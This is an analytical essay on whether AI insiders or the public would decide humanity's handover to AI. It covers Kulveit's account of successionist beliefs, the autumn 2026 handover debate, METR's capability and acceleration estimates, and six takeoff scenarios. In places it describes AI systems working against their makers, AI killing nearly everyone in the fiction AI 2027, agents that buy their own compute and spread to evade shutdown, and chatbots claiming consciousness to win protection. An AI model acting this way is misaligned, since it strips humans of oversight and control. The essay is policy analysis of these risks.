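Kulveit also lists kinds of distress that anyone can feel, such as grief at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, and the fear of ending up on the wrong side of history. He expects the pressure to increase as advanced AI gets nearer, and to be strongest among people with close social ties to its developers.

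People then build an answer from ideas they already have. Some extend anti-racism to conclude that preferring humans to machines is bigotry, and others extend ideas about family to conclude that AIs are our children and should inherit the world. Accepting replacement is only one possible answer, and Kulveit considers it less common than believing that the risk is low or that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI).

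Chatbots may also spread these ideas. A chatbot that convinces users it is conscious can win their time, money and protection, so chatbots that make such claims may multiply where nobody moderates them. But companies want their assistants to seem harmless. Kulveit thinks these pressures together produce mostly gentle talk of partnership between humans and machines, and he is unsure what effect this talk has.

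This account is plausible, but Kulveit gives no measurements to support it. Believing that superintelligence is a fairy tale relieves distress about AI at least as well as believing that it should replace us, so the account doesn't explain why someone would adopt one belief rather than the other. To test it, a researcher could show a vivid description of the risks to a random half of a group of engineers, and see whether they then agreed more with arguments for replacement than the other half did. Kulveit's critics could apply the same reasoning to him, because people who fear AI may find it comforting to think that their opponents are rationalising.

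### The handover debate of autumn 2026

The debate over handover is a rough test, although handover is a milder idea than the one Kulveit had in mind because it would keep humans alive. In October Alexander defended handover in an essay called "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander finds it plausible that humans might serve their own interests best by putting aligned AIs in charge. In the version he seems to prefer, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it shared their values, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

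Teslo made two main objections in November. She doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and she cannot see where most of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's condition that people must first be satisfied partly answers her first objection, if they ever could be satisfied. The second is harder to answer. Supporters of handover could promise a vote, but judging by the Blue Rose poll, they would probably lose it at present.

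The argument then reached the AI companies, where Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI joined Amodei in rejecting the idea. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. The closest thing to a contradiction was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which Mowshowitz did not think represented Amodei's own view.

Williams was unconvinced. One of his reasons is that handover is a mainstream view in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the movement is highly influential at Anthropic. That is a reason to ask Amodei the question but weak evidence about his answer. Amodei's consistent record does not settle the matter either, because it consists of public statements.

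Some evidence fits Kulveit's account. Teslo estimates that handover is more popular inside AI companies than in the wider safety community, and far less popular with the public. Some insiders also talk as if nobody could prevent it. Mowshowitz quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines whatever their original goal was.

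But the same pattern would appear if people who already admired AI were more likely to take jobs building it. The belief also does not seem to comfort everyone who holds it. The man at a large lab who told Teslo that he could see no alternative to AI rule was resigned to it, and nothing he said cast him as a hero.

So far, the account fits people outside the companies badly. Distress about AI has probably risen since 2021, and Americans have become less sympathetic to machines over the same period. A likely reason is that most people lose nothing by opposing AI, so they can deal with their fear by getting angry, whereas an engineer may have to resign first. If this is right, successionist ideas should spread among the public mainly to those who would lose something by opposing AI, such as people with a chatbot companion or a business built around one.

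### Whether publicity has spread acceptance or resistance

Publicity seems to have produced more resistance than acceptance, at least in what people say openly. By late November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly rejected handover, and each had reason to look more committed to human control than the other. Executives presumably would not compete over this if they thought customers and voters wanted AI to rule them.

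The debate has reached few people. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned his followers about "handoverism" in a post that Parekh shows had 136,000 views, about one eight-hundredth as many as Coxon's. No pollster has yet asked the public about handover both before and after the autumn, so the Blue Rose poll shows that the idea is unpopular but not whether publicity made it so.

A hostile public reaction could also hide growing private acceptance. Alexander has many readers in the technology industry, and an argument that repels most Americans may still persuade some of the people building AI. Persuading only 50 engineers would not show up in a national poll, but it could matter a great deal if they had unusual access or made it normal at their company to plan for a handover.

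### What the public can do to insiders

Voters choose the officials who regulate AI companies, so they can restrain insiders without persuading any of them. Studies of opinion and policy provide fairly good evidence of this kind of influence in general, but for frontier AI the evidence is mainly state laws and local votes on data centres.

Social disapproval may work faster, by making AI companies unpleasant places to work. The best evidence comes from Project Maven, Google's drone contract with the Pentagon. Employees warned in their petition that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*. Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) quotes one employee who resigned as asking, "if I can't recommend people join here, then why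 am I still here?"

This is weak evidence. The petitioners wanted Google to drop the contract, which gave them a strong motive to predict that keeping it would hurt recruitment. One person's reason for leaving does not show how many others felt the same, or whether Google had any trouble replacing them. Google's managers may also have been responding more to their own employees' opinions than to the public's. A better test would compare the change in the number of people accepting job offers from Anthropic and OpenAI after Coxon's post with the change at other technology companies over the same months. The companies have those numbers but have not published them.

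Money makes disapproval easier to bear. Parekh estimates that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, was probably worth more than $20 billion after the company went public in November. Few employees have nearly that much, but many people will put up with awkward conversations for a small fraction of it.

Public disapproval could backfire. If the employees who mind it most leave, those who stay will care less about what the public thinks. Kulveit's account also suggests that telling people their work is monstrous may add to the distress that makes a heroic story about replacement attractive. No study has measured either effect at an AI company.

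Public pressure is more likely to sway insiders who already have doubts. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Teslo said that some of the people building AI "want to be stopped by an external force" because they feel they cannot stop on their own. She did not say how many. A law that slowed every company at once would give those people what they want without any of them having to resign or trust a rival's staff to keep a pledge.

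## Which group decides under which scenario

A law that slowed every company at once would have to take effect before humans lost the ability to recover control. Whether it could depends on how much time passes between the first sign of danger and that point, and on how long public alarm takes to produce binding action. If the danger takes months to develop and the law takes years, even a unanimous public could fail to prevent the loss of control.

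### How far AI could advance while a law is on its way

Call the first length D and the second B, and let A be the delay between the first sign of danger and public alarm. The public can act in time only if

A + B < D.

For the attack on Hugging Face, A was about two months. B varies much more. Germany passed its nuclear phase-out law less than four months after the Fukushima accident. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models did not apply to companies until a year later.

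This example assumes that D is 12 months, the longer end of Dario Amodei's estimate for a dangerous swarm of agents, and that the alarm comes after two months. A law as quick as Germany's would then arrive six months early, while one as slow as the EU's would arrive two and a half years late.

AI would also have changed a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the *time horizon* of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. A two-year term in the US House of Representatives spans nearly seven doublings, and

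2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100.

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continued for a full House term, that would rise to 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Over forty months, it would double eleven times, increasing by a factor of more than 2,000. EU legislators have already had to deal with AI changing while they worked on a law. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so they had to add some.

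But a model that can do tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. The measure only requires a model to succeed half the time. A plan that needed ten such successes in a row would work about once in a thousand attempts, though a model that could fail unnoticed could keep trying. Progress is also easiest to see on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

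Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of task length, so the finding gives more reason to doubt the early part of the trend than the recent part.

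How dangerous a model is also depends on its goals, what it can access and how well people have defended their systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused serious trouble even though they couldn't do a year's work unaided.

People disagree widely about how capable an AI would have to be to escape human control, but exponential growth makes this disagreement less important. Suppose the threshold is a task that would take one person a year, or about 2,000 hours. METR's trend, starting from 27 hours, reaches that in 22 months. A threshold a hundred times higher would take 46 months, only two years longer. The doubling time matters much more. If it were a year, even the lower threshold would be more than six years away.

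### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The most detailed evidence on the speed of takeoff comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

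Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did so to avoid helping rival developers. The published part relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

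Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research work would have to speed up about ten times to double the pace of progress. (Cotra is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on computing power and on the efficiency of its training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, research work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity.

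The same square relationship also limits the acceleration. On these assumptions, doubling the rate of improvement in methods again would take another fourfold increase in research work, and more as the easy ideas run out. The acceleration compounds only if AI can supply that increase. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, five years' worth of progress takes two and a half years. If the first year's worth takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all five take less than a year. Congress might be able to respond in the first case but almost certainly not in the second.

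Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed nothing that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in response to METR's figures. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably prefer AI researchers with no humans to the best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. Since one assessment changed their views this much, they may have to revise them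 again.

The case for slower progress comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with measurements from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models.

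At METR's rate, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or an 18-month delay. The growth rate matters more. Naam found that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer. Four months is a short record, though, and critics replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has not published such data and may be further ahead.

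The evidence makes a takeoff lasting only months plausible enough to plan for, though it doesn't show that one is likely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, eight months before the November 2028 congressional elections in the United States.

### Six situations compared

The table shows which group decides the outcome in each scenario, assuming that some insiders accept AI replacing or ruling humanity and most of the public does not. That assumption seems roughly true today.

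| Situation | Decisive group | Mechanism | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff inside one secretive company | Insiders, mainly its leaders | The public finds out too late | A law already in force, or an early leak |
| Fast takeoff in a state-run programme | Insiders in government | Officials control both the system and the information | An election in time, or informed legislators who control the money |
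| Slow takeoff among several regulated companies | The public | Voters have time to change laws and officials | Low salience, or foreign rivals who refuse to slow down |
| Openly released models that anyone can run | Insiders before release, a few individuals afterwards | Nobody can recall the weights | A need for large data centres that governments can close |
| Autocracy with weak public influence | The rulers | No election can remove them | Mass refusal while the state still needs people |
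| Gradual disempowerment | The public at first, later perhaps nobody | People lose influence as their work loses value | Political rights that survive the loss of work |

### Fast takeoff in a company or a government

A company going through a fast takeoff would know about it before anyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a private version of the same document, called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review came out in November, three months after the public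 document. That is very little time for a legislature to act, but it is most of a doubling at METR's rate.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known fictional account of this situation and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, an imaginary company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses AI to speed up its research. An insider then leaks evidence that its newest system is working against its makers. The public is furious, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by setting up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

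That committee chooses between the story's two endings. If it slows down and replaces the suspect system, a small group of people keeps control of AI. If it keeps racing because it fears China, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The committee's members are decisive, since a few changed votes would switch the ending. Public anger helped to put officials on the committee but did not determine how they voted, even though voters in the story worry about AI far more than voters do now.

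The story shows how a leak can come early enough to change who makes the decision but too late for voters to make it. An earlier leak or a slower system would have left time for an election. The story is not evidence that events would go this way.

In a state-run programme, the most powerful insider is a president or a minister. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. Americans elected Harry Truman vice president in November 1944 without knowing about the project. Truman learned the details only after becoming president the following April, and within four months the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan. In July, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging restraint, but it did not reach Truman before the bombs fell.

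Changing public opinion about atomic bombs in 1944 would have had no effect, because the public had never heard of them. The scientists had access but no authority, and the government hardly needed them once the bombs existed. An AI programme would differ because voters already know about AI and could elect a president who promised not to run such a programme. Legislators could also refuse to fund it if someone told them what the money was for.

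### Slow takeoff and the plan for 2040

If the transition takes several years and involves several companies, the public gains influence relative to insiders. No single company's staff can decide the outcome, because a rival will carry on without them, but a law can bind every company. Voters also have time to replace officials who ignore them. The public's main weakness is that few voters treat the issue as a priority, which leaves the details of the law to lobbyists.

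A slow takeoff may have to be deliberate. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a plan for one, as a recommendation and not a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team's reason is close to the worry about insiders. Without a delay, the team argues, "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, even if companies succeed in making AI obedient.

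The plan requires governments to make AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing, and to let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments must also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence with data centres as targets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check their work without being able to copy the finished systems.

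The plan depends mostly on the public's patience. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had an 80 percent chance of producing a president who kept the deal, it would have a 64 percent chance of lasting through both, not counting the chance that the Chinese government changes its mind. American voters could therefore end the delay but could not maintain it alone, because the plan needs both governments and either could end it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

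A slow takeoff does not guarantee that humans stay in charge. Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. If that is right, ten extra years would give the public time to refuse, but also to get used to the idea.

### Models that anyone can run

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers has full access, so the distinction between insiders and the public disappears and the company's internal approval rules no longer matter. Before publication, the decision rests with the company's leaders and any legislators who could stop them.

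Once many people can run a dangerous model, the outcome depends on the least scrupulous of them. Suppose ten million people can run it and one in a million would turn it against humanity. On average, ten people would try. If a campaign dissuaded 90 percent of such people, there would still be about a 63 percent chance that somebody tried, and dissuading 99 percent would leave about a 10 percent chance. The opinions of the other 9,999,990 would make no direct difference, though those people could report suspicious behaviour or pay for better defences.

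The public regains its influence if a model needs a large data centre to do serious harm, because governments can find and close large data centres. That safeguard could weaken. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. An agent renting small amounts of capacity from hundreds of companies would be much harder to shut down than one running in a single data centre.

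### Where voters cannot remove the government

In an autocracy the rulers decide, but they still depend on soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the threat of a coup or an uprising discourages the worst abuses. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against strict COVID-19 controls, and the government dropped most of them on 7 December. The protests were probably not the only reason, since the controls were hurting the economy and failing to contain a more infectious variant. Still, the protests suggest that a public without a vote can sometimes influence its government.

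Rulers have a selfish reason to oppose handover, because an AI that governed everyone would govern them too. But they also have a selfish reason to replace officials and soldiers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems that the state can control would not take bribes, build rival power bases or disobey for reasons of conscience. A ruler could therefore remove the people able to resist, purely to stay in power, and have nobody left to help if the AI later disobeyed. Public refusal would change the outcome only if it came before that replacement was far advanced.

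### When the state no longer needs people's work

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to democracies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't function without them. In the United States, workers' pay has been around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This need helped produce public education and wider political rights.

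If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, and governments would get more of their revenue from taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to respond to their citizens. AI police and soldiers would make protest less threatening to governments. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and interpret existing ones. The companies that profited could spend their growing wealth on influencing public opinion and policy, which would make these changes harder to reverse.

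This can happen even if nobody wants AI to replace humanity. A manager who cares deeply about humanity may still replace a department with AI for fear that a competitor will do it first. Persuading one company to stop would achieve little, because competitors that continued would take its customers. Voters could do more, through taxes, ownership rules or limits on which public offices AI may fill. They would have to act while politicians still had practical reasons to listen to them, and probably in many countries at once, since a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Public acquiescence is more dangerous here than in the other five situations, because people could lose their influence without ever facing a clear choice.

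One objection is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. Pensioners produce relatively little, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was already one before it found the oil. These examples suggest that political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But neither example is as extreme as the case in the argument, since most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and pensioners live in countries that depend on their children's work.

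*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that technology keeps advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several such scenarios. If mass unemployment led to unrest, bankruptcies or attacks on data centres, AI progress might slow before people were completely disempowered. That would give the public another chance to act, though in much worse conditions.

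### Rules made before a fast takeoff

Conclusions about who decides in a fast takeoff apply only to the takeoff itself. If voters had already won a law requiring outside evaluators to approve each large training run, a secretive company's leaders would have to persuade people they did not employ. Public opinion in 2027 could then be decisive in a 2029 takeoff, even if nobody outside the company heard of it until it was over.

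Such a law would have to work without waiting for a court. The threat of 20 years in prison, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, may deter someone who expects a trial. For someone who sees only a one in ten chance that courts will still have power over them after the takeoff, it amounts to an expected sentence of two years, and a committed successionist might ignore even that. The law would depend much less on what insiders expect if it required permission in advance or let someone outside the company cut off the computers.

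Legislators would also have to choose a measurable trigger. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the speed of progress. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so a legal duty to pause at 2 would begin with an argument about statistics. A legislature could reduce the problem by making the company prove that it was below the threshold, or by choosing something easier to measure, such as the computing power it used.

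### Whether public hostility leads to secrecy

A hostile public may get better laws passed, but it also gives companies a reason to hide their work. They could keep their best models for internal use, publish less about them, or move the work to countries and military sites where local voters have no say. Governments that feared losing a race might help them.

Suppose a takeoff has a 70 percent chance of happening in the open, and the public has a 20 percent chance of forcing a halt if it does but no chance if it happens in secret. The overall chance of a halt is then 14 percent. If growing anger doubles the public's chance of success to 40 percent but lowers the chance of an open takeoff to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to 20 percent. The anger would backfire only if it caused so much secrecy that the chance of an open takeoff fell below 35 percent, half its original level. These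 numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

There is little sign of that so far. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence for competitive reasons, and OpenAI published its internal measurements when most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. Frontier AI also needs huge buildings and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Large projects can still be kept secret, though. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. But a wartime government with censorship powers could keep that secret more easily than a company whose staff can resign and post about it.

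Public rules can also limit secrecy in ways that lawmakers never planned. US law requires a company to file a document before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic wrote in its filing that it might imminently meet its threshold. Congress created the requirement in 1933 to protect investors after the Wall Street crash. A company that stayed private would not have to file this document, and neither would a government programme.
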